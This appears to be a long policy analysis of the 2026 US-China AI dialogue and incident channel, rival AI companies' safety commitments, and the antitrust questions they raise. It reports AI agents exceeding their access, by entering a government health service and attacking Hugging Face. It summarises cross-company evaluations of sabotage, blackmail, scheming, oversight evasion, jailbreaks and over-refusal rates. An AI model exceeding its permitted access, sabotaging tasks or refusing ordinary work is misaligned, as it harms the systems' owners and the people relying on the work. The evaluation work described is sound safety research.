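When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. By mid-September their officials had still not met. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that a session before Xi's state visit now looked "entirely unlikely" (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*). Meanwhile, China's foreign ministry publicly accused Washington of fearmongering, and Trump called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax".

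Kennedy's forecast was proved wrong within a few days. On Sunday 20 September, at the start of a round of trade talks, Bessent discussed AI with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, much as the Geneva readouts had. Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, according to a Chinese-language report by Now Finance. Bessent hoped they would work out protocols for the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and non-state hackers. Kennedy's other forecast, that the summit would produce few if any guardrails, was closer to the truth.

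### Two names and two deadlines

The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and Beijing published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
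| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two deadlines differ slightly. A meeting on 30 October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. A meeting in late November would meet the Chinese deadline, and would also meet the American one unless "by November" means before the month begins. China's commerce ministry used a third wording, "before the end of November", according to Global Times. The differences look more like loose drafting than a dispute.

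The names came from a real difference. On 22 September Trump had announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. After the summit the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China neither confirmed nor denied the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. A foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing respected the American choice of words. The fuller reply, in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), added that the parties could talk more and "seek consensus" as the technology developed. This was probably a polite refusal, since they would not need to seek consensus on a term Xi had already accepted.

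Some reporters missed this or wrote before they could know it. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) stated as fact that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed the same claim to the White House. The attribution was safer and added only a few words.

The difference in names has done little practical harm so far because each government knows what the other means, but it could mislead outsiders about the scope of the talks. Specialists use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would surpass people in every field, as Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* explained to its Romanian readers. Someone who sees the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" might reasonably think the governments are discussing whether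 to build such systems. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, had urged Washington to have that discussion, with mutual monitoring to ensure neither country pursued self-improving AI, but the published terms don't mention the idea.

### Triggers, staff and the steps after a warning

According to the White House, the two countries had "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. In November most of the details were still missing. EconoTimes found in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after a warning. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the kind of information a warning should contain was also unclear.

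Some of this was due to haste. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. This person said that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. According to the commentary, officials still had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would follow if a government failed to report one. A penalty for not reporting would make the channel a much stronger commitment than anything in the September texts.

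Specialists differed widely on what should trigger the incident channel. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The Chinese commentary called for both governments to be told at once when a model escaped or got out of control.

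| Case | Triolo | Chan | 玉渊谭天 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent enters a closed part of a Chinese statistics website but takes no personal records | Report | Probably no report | Probably report |
| An American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's network | Report | Report | Report |
| A model escapes its test environment but never leaves its developer's network | No report | No report | Possibly report |

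The first case resembles a real incident from June 2026, when an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials using Chan's standard could have said nothing, and Chinese officials using Triolo's would have accused them of hiding the incident.

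With a low threshold for warnings, Chinese duty officers might stop reading them carefully. If American companies' agents accidentally entered Chinese systems ten times a month, Beijing would receive 120 warnings a year, nearly all of them trivial. But a government that waits for proof of serious harm will often be warning a victim that already knows about the incident and may know more about it than the government does. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, in July, OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face alerted it.

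Deciding what to include in a warning is harder still. A deliberate attacker would also claim an accident, so a convincing warning needs evidence, such as activity logs, the name of the model and the time its developer shut it down. But these are the details a company, and probably its government, would least want to give a rival. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Chan suggested starting with technical facts that reveal nothing important. These would be easier to agree on but might not persuade anyone in a crisis. An agreed template for notifications could at least settle in advance which facts a government must send.

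Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Most incidents would be much smaller, and technical staff could deal with them. Either way, the recipient would need to know whether it may block the agent or should wait for the sender to stop it. Researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one government could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

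### A safety dialogue inside trade talks

China's commerce ministry said the dialogue came under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, and listed the agreement on AI among the results of that round of trade talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) instead said that the two sides had reached the agreement during Xi's state visit. Bessent talked mainly about security risks, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that chip controls were not on the agenda.

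Holding the talks under the trade consultations had practical advantages. Bessent and He were meeting anyway, and both could take problems directly to their presidents. The Geneva talks were not attached to a regular meeting, and they ended after one round.

The arrangement also made it easier for other disputes to affect the AI talks. The two men responsible for discussing a runaway AI agent were also negotiating tariffs, so a disagreement about farm purchases could delay a meeting about accidents. The yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement were less exposed to this because the officers who ran them had no trade dispute to settle. A finance ministry is also an unusual recipient for urgent messages about software. Triolo expected the work to go to existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

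Beijing may have handled AI as part of trade in order to exchange cooperation on safety for access to chips, but convenience explains the choice just as well.

### A hotline, a slowdown or a small step

The most popular comparison was with the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline, which was actually a teleprinter link, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. The comparison fits the purpose of the AI channel, since both lines exist to stop a government from misjudging an event. It is less helpful about who would use the AI channel and how often. People expect a nuclear hotline to be used only in the worst crises, but on Triolo's standard the AI channel would carry a message after every unauthorised intrusion. Frequent use would then be a sign that the channel was working, but it might alarm anyone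 thinking of the red telephone.

Other readers could easily have seen the agreement as the start of a joint slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had argued for pacing the development of the most advanced AI and said this would require cooperation with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for stricter regulation. ChinaTechNews opened its report of the summit with these calls and said that fear of the technology obliged the two leading powers to respond, so a reader could infer that Trump and Xi were answering Amodei.

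Little else supports that inference. The terms include nothing about the speed of development, and at the time of the summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent told CNBC that AI laboratories could slow their own research whenever they liked, which left the decision with the companies. In Shenzhen two months later, Trump still said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. An incident channel might one day help governments negotiate a slowdown, because officials who have dealt honestly with accidents will know each other and the technology better. Sisson thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. But neither president had said he wanted to use this one to work toward a slowdown.

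The fear of making a concession predated the summit. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and that senior officials doubted whether anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Those doubts would be serious for a treaty that limited the training of new models, but they matter much less for a channel, which restricts nothing. If China never sent a warning, the United States would be no worse off than before, provided it had not relied on receiving one.

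A concession of status is harder to rule out. Berkowitz thought the pact acknowledged that China was serious competition, much as Pedrozo thought the 1972 naval agreement had raised the Soviet Navy's prestige. Chan saw signs of Chinese weakness, since China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, doubted that Beijing would want a negotiated solution while it believed it was at a disadvantage. Nothing in the three sentences helps to decide between these views.

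Early assessments of the agreement's importance differed just as much. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They published on Friday afternoon, hours before the White House released its fact sheet, but they were arguably still right on Saturday, since each government had published its own summary and neither had produced a signed text. CBS News found no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts valued the new working groups. On the same day, The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) cited analysts who thought the AI channel might prove to be the most important result of the visit.

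CBS described more accurately what the governments had done. The News International may prove right about the long run, but that will depend on the triggers, staff and procedures that officials had put off.

### What the senators asked for

On 23 September, two days before the fact sheet, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Trump with 16 colleagues about the coming talks. They supported the dialogue but wanted it to cover far more than accidents. Their proposed topics included standards for developing and testing AI, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying that each country kept to the terms.

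The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, said the senators were calling for a "formal agreement". But in the passages it quotes from their letter, the senators mainly ask for discussions, although their request for verification assumes that an agreement would follow.

None of the senators' subjects appears in the September terms, though two appeared in weaker form in the plans that Bessent announced in November. A senator who had hoped for enforceable standards could reasonably complain that Trump obtained too little in September, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he had given something away.

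### Chip rules three days before a summit

Bessent described those plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to have a direct channel for serious incidents. The Chinese commentary's list overlapped with his mainly on incident reports. It also included a shared definition of major risks and a larger role for other countries, neither of which Bessent had mentioned.

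Six days later the Commerce Department released new restrictions on Chinese access to American chips. American rules already limited the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and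 Brazil, with an exemption for American companies there.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed the work. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Bessent's department had therefore helped draft restrictions aimed at China while he was preparing for talks with Beijing.

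Bessent had never offered chips in exchange for the dialogue, and Greer had said they were not on the agenda, but a suspicious observer in Beijing could still take the rule as proof that the dialogue was insincere. The rule's timing probably had more to do with American politics. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed it to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had just resigned. Chen Hong, a Shanghai academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between government departments. Cantwell had also accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China, and saw no contradiction between this and asking for a wide safety agreement with the same country.

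### Whether Beijing linked chips to safety

If Beijing had decided to tie AI safety to chip export controls, it could have postponed the dialogue or demanded looser controls as a condition of holding it. It had used nuclear arms control talks this way in 2024, in its dispute with Washington over Taiwan.

China's statements in November came fairly close to linkage. Before the rule appeared, a China Daily editorial had favoured AI cooperation but complained that Washington was promoting it while restricting high-technology exports. On 17 November the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the two presidents' "important consensus", according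 to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The September terms on AI contain no promise about chips, so the two ministries must have been referring to something broader, perhaps the trade truce or the summit's pledge of a constructive relationship. Americans had made the same kind of complaint about the Basic Principles. But neither ministry's statement mentioned the AI dialogue, even though the commerce ministry had described the dialogue as part of the trade consultations and could easily have threatened it.

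Beijing's actions suggest that it kept the issues apart, at least for a few weeks. Xi met Trump as planned, and the two sides agreed to maintain their trade truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headline's phrase "minimum guardrails" was firmer than anything Trump had described. American and Chinese officers also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

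This was an easy test, though. China was hosting a large regional summit and wanted the truce to continue, so it had strong reasons to avoid a breakdown that week. The officers' meeting was annual, and both militaries had probably scheduled it well before the rule came out. The test would be harder if a serious AI incident happened during a trade dispute and Beijing had to decide whether to answer the phone.

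Washington also kept the issues separate. It went ahead with the rule instead of delaying it until after the summit to protect the talks, and Bessent defended the restrictions on television the day after Trump and Xi met. Both actions were good evidence against reading the September agreement as a sign that export controls would loosen.

### The missing November session

Reporters disagreed on whether the next session would be the first or the second. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, said that officials were expected to hold their "first AI dialogue" in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry counted the September exchange between Bessent and He as the first, and the White House's phrase "the next exchange" suggests that Washington did too. The difference matters a little, because cancelling a first session would have meant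 that the dialogue never began.

The Shenzhen summit ended without an announcement that the session had taken place. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, in an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption in the article still described the session as due that month. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the session for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade consultations. No other report appears to give that date. UDN also wrote that the September agreement had called for a session in the last quarter of the year, but neither official text includes that timing.

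It is unclear whether the officials met on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a readout of a second session, the names of the people who would staff the channel or a definition of an incident. The officials may have missed their deadline, or met and agreed to say nothing while they worked on the details, and outsiders could not tell which.

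## Safety commitments between rival AI companies, 2025–2026

American AI companies have also made narrow safety commitments. Like the American and Chinese governments, they compete hard but share an interest in avoiding accidents. They must also obey competition law. The two governments can agree to build fewer missiles, but two companies that agree to sell less, or to improve their products more slowly, may be breaking the law. Anyone who mistakes a safety commitment for an agreed slowdown may therefore suspect the companies of an offence, and four customers sued on those grounds in September 2026.

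### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

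Each company tested the other's models through the public API that outside developers use to send text to a model and receive its answers. As its main concession, each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models that would otherwise have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe models without some of their usual protection, and don't show how ChatGPT would behave. Anthropic's researchers also couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. They left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with their tools.

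Anthropic mainly wanted to know what a model might try to do in a difficult situation, such as help a user commit a crime, encourage a user's delusions or evade human oversight. A version of Claude played the users and invented the situations, and another Claude model scored the answers. The main scores are averages over about 1,250 long conversations.

OpenAI tested whether Claude would follow a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, resist "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to bypass safety training), make up facts, or scheme. In one test, the developer's instructions contained a secret password, and the user asked for a poem whose first letters would spell it. Claude Opus 4 did not reveal the password and wrote a poem that spelled "mushroom" instead.

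Anthropic found no model from either company egregiously misaligned, but all of them did something concerning in the simulations.

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and their methods show why. Anthropic had built its text-only test setup for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6% of conversations. In a test of whether models would resort to blackmail, Anthropic had to change the scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so it couldn't compare their scores with the other models' scores. Some of OpenAI's trick conversations came from people who had been trying to break OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude word for word. This could also favour Claude, because attacks developed against one model may work less well on another.

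The sabotage test results could easily be misread. Each model had to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Claude succeeded much more often, and Bowman and colleagues wrote that in absolute terms it posed "a much greater risk than OpenAI's" models. In the next sentence they attributed most of the difference to their own tools, which discarded the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns. A reporter who quoted only the first sentence would have alarmed and misled readers.

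### How the results became a ranking

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) ranked the models, reporting that o3 had behaved most robustly and that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with abuse. Anthropic had already compared the models in its opening summary, which said that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better overall. The caveats came later. A company that doesn't want readers to rank models should probably not begin with a comparison.

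The models' ranking also depends on the test. In extreme scenarios, o3 inappropriately refused requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. When OpenAI tested for made-up facts, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 40 wrong. The first makes far fewer errors but gives only 15 correct answers, compared with 50 for the second, so which is better may depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

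VentureBeat presented the exercise as advice for buyers. It reported that the companies thought cross-testing would help businesses choose the models best suited to them, but the OpenAI sentence it quoted was about exposing models to new and harder tests. It also listed o4-mini among the reasoning models that both companies had found resistant to jailbreaks, although Anthropic had found it worse than o3 at refusing to help with misuse. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by then, so the results were a poor guide to its latest product. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* more carefully said that the results "defied simple conclusions".

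These rankings probably did little immediate harm, but they could discourage further tests. A company that expects newspapers to rank it last has a reason to decline the next exchange, or to offer only its safest model. OpenAI and Anthropic had shown each other their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, but this couldn't stop journalists from ranking the companies.

The exercise was also weak evidence of a wider alliance. Each company showed some confidence in accepting that its rival would publish unflattering findings, but neither promised to repeat the exercise. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of their safety testing.

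### One pledge in a plan of three steps

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which he proposed slowing AI development. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a misaligned system could do. He set out three steps but committed Anthropic to only one of them.

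| Step | What it involves | Who would have to act | Status when he published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers with ongoing access like an employee's | Each AI company | Anthropic committed itself |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, with government support | Proposal |
| Global coordination | An attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments | Governments | Proposal |

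The evaluators would come from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. They would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it was following its own safety practices. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An evaluator working inside the company might notice that engineers had switched off a monitoring system, which a visiting tester would miss because they see only the model the company submits.

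This makes the pledge a fairly credible signal about safety practices, because a company that meant to ignore its own rules would be inviting evaluators to see it break them. The pledge is very weak evidence about how fast a company will develop models, since it could welcome evaluators, follow all its own rules and still train new models as fast as its computers allowed.

However, Amodei made the pledge hard to separate from the slowdown. He bolded the sentence "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but readers who saw only the bold sentence would have missed this.

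In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He had also turned the wider proposals into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objected that even the standards Anthropic held up as an example were "woefully inadequate". Critics like him worry that people will mistake a modest measure for a sufficient one.

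### Agreeing with an essay

Sam Altman of OpenAI responded the same day, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He added that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI (called SpaceXAI in some reports) wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

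The word "agree" probably caused much of the trouble that followed, because it can mean either sharing an opinion or promising to act. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, but he promised only to let in evaluators. Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

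Some reporters distinguished the promise to give outside evaluators access from the opinion that the pace should slow. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) used "grants" in its headline for the access and "calls" for the slower pace. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan.

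Some news reports presented the companies as acting together. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French report, first said that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that they wanted to slow the development of their models, then called this a "collective slowdown" in the next sentence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* said in its headline that the companies were facing a lawsuit "for agreeing to slow AI development", although whether they had agreed was in dispute.

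OpenAI's own decisions made the mistake easier to make. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed other work after the Hugging Face attack. A reader who knew this and then saw Altman agreeing with Amodei could easily have assumed the two were connected. But OpenAI announced its first pause in August, before the essay appeared, and a company doesn't need anyone else's consent to slow its own work.

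Critics also disagreed about Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a fair criticism of the voluntary pledge, but less fair to the whole essay, in which Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy to a plan that didn't go nearly far enough. He also quoted Global Times, which saw an attempt to curb China's AI development.

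The Chinese reading has some basis, because Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead and keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. But that reading applies only to his wider plan, since an evaluator based at Anthropic doesn't slow down any company in China.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its wording. Each company committed itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

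1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
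4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". No regulator can fine a company just for violating it, although a company that falsely tells customers it complies might break ordinary laws against deception.

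Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or require a particular testing method. A company could hire an auditor for two weeks a year, decide which records the auditor sees, send the report only to its board committee, and still plausibly claim to have kept the accord. Amodei later wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. This is a little generous. Both involve outsiders, but the accord doesn't call for giving them ongoing access like an employee's.

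### Regulation, self-policing or publicity

The Trump administration treated the AI Responsibility Accord as an alternative to regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, called the accord part of a "voluntary regulatory framework" and reported that Trump had described the approach as corporate "self-policing". In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

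Self-policing is the more accurate description, since each company can choose its own auditor and its directors receive the findings. The term understates the third layer, because an outside auditor may find things that a company's staff would have missed or kept quiet about, though the auditor can't force the company to act on the findings.

Publicity is harder to rule out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump signed his order on the new name, "super intelligence", the same day, which made the occasion look partly like a rebranding. Newsroom America summarises a Newsweek commentary that called morality a poor way to regulate advanced AI.

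The best way to test whether the commitments are just publicity is to see whether any company does something it wouldn't otherwise have done. Anthropic had already promised 17 days earlier to admit outside evaluators, so its signature added little on that point. The commitments would change more at a company that had never let an outsider examine its controls. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the commitments should give people more confidence that each company's technology would work as intended. The signatures alone don't justify that confidence, since nearly every leading American developer was willing to sign, but an auditor's findings might.

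### What rivals may share and what they may not limit

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals may usually tell each other about a safety problem, because each remains free to decide what to make and when to sell it. A bakery does not hurt customers by warning a rival that a certain oven catches fire, but if the two agree to bake 100 fewer loaves a day, bread becomes scarcer and they can charge more for it.

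The same reasoning applies to slower improvement. Suppose two AI companies each charge $20 a month, and competition would lead both to release a better model in March. They agree to wait until September. A subscriber pays $120 over those six months for the older model and can't get the better one by switching to the rival. A court could see this as harm even if both companies wanted more time for testing.

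A safety rationale does not automatically protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that said they had to stop racing because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

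John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the AI companies had put themselves in a difficult position by the way they described their plans. He said competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only then at its stated purpose. In his view, the companies should have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and presented slower releases only as a consequence of that work.

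David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more optimistic. He argued that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that it is protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets rivals accept restrictions they reasonably need for a legitimate joint project. For example, two companies testing a new safeguard together might agree not to release the models involved until the test is over. A six-month delay to every new model would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

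Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers worked together legally on technology for cleaner exhausts, but then agreed not to clean them any better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, warned that AI companies could face similar charges if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. A shared safety standard should therefore set a minimum that each company is free to exceed.

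Holland & Knight advised that prosecutors or customers could portray a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law protects such agreements only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, mainly reduces the damages that qualifying joint research projects might have to pay and requires courts to weigh the projects' benefits.

Companies also lack official guidance. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The guidelines had described "safety zones" in which companies could normally cooperate without a challenge. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a replacement. They had not issued one when AI Central published its analysis.

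The law probably treats the commitments and proposals of 2025 and 2026 quite differently:

| Commitment or proposal | Does it limit what companies release, or when? | Likely concern under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 cross-tests | No | Low |
| The evaluator pledges | No | Low |
| The accord's meetings on standards | Not by themselves | Depends on what the companies agree there |
| Amodei's proposed limits on progress | Yes | High without legislation |

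Trump's signature on the accord doesn't change the third row. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval of a scheme by oil companies didn't give the companies antitrust immunity, because only Congress could grant it.

### The charge of collusion

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026). They claimed that the companies had agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow AI development, and that the slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

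The plaintiffs objected to what their complaint called the "shortcut" of collective restraint. They accepted that each company could slow its own work for safety, and they didn't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs' evidence included a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories wanted governments to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research. If the plaintiffs do not object to lobbying, this statement is useful to them only as background, and their case rests mainly on what the executives wrote on 12 September.

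Those posts are fairly weak evidence of a deal. Rivals can hold the same opinion, or even behave in the same way, without having agreed to, and American courts generally require more than that to find an agreement. The published statements don't set a date, a limit on speed or a penalty for companies that don't comply, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. The public record doesn't show a deal, though private messages between the companies might.

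The plaintiffs were right that Amodei wanted companies to coordinate limits on progress. But he had also written that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, and he hoped the government would mediate the discussions "or at least enable" them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin its own work. He was writing about giving the public confidence in safety, which evaluators could do without any limit on output, but a suspicious reader could take his reply as a plan to go ahead without permission.

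David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. The more plausible worry is that the accord's meetings could lead the six signatories to adopt a standard that only very large companies could afford to meet, which would hurt smaller competitors. AI Central argued that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. Embedded evaluators are less of a concern because each company admits them to its own offices, though a law requiring them at every company could also burden small developers.

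However, AI Central overstated how far the companies had gone when it described joint evaluations and other safety work as "a web of mutual obligation". The 2025 tests left neither OpenAI nor Anthropic with any continuing duty to the other.

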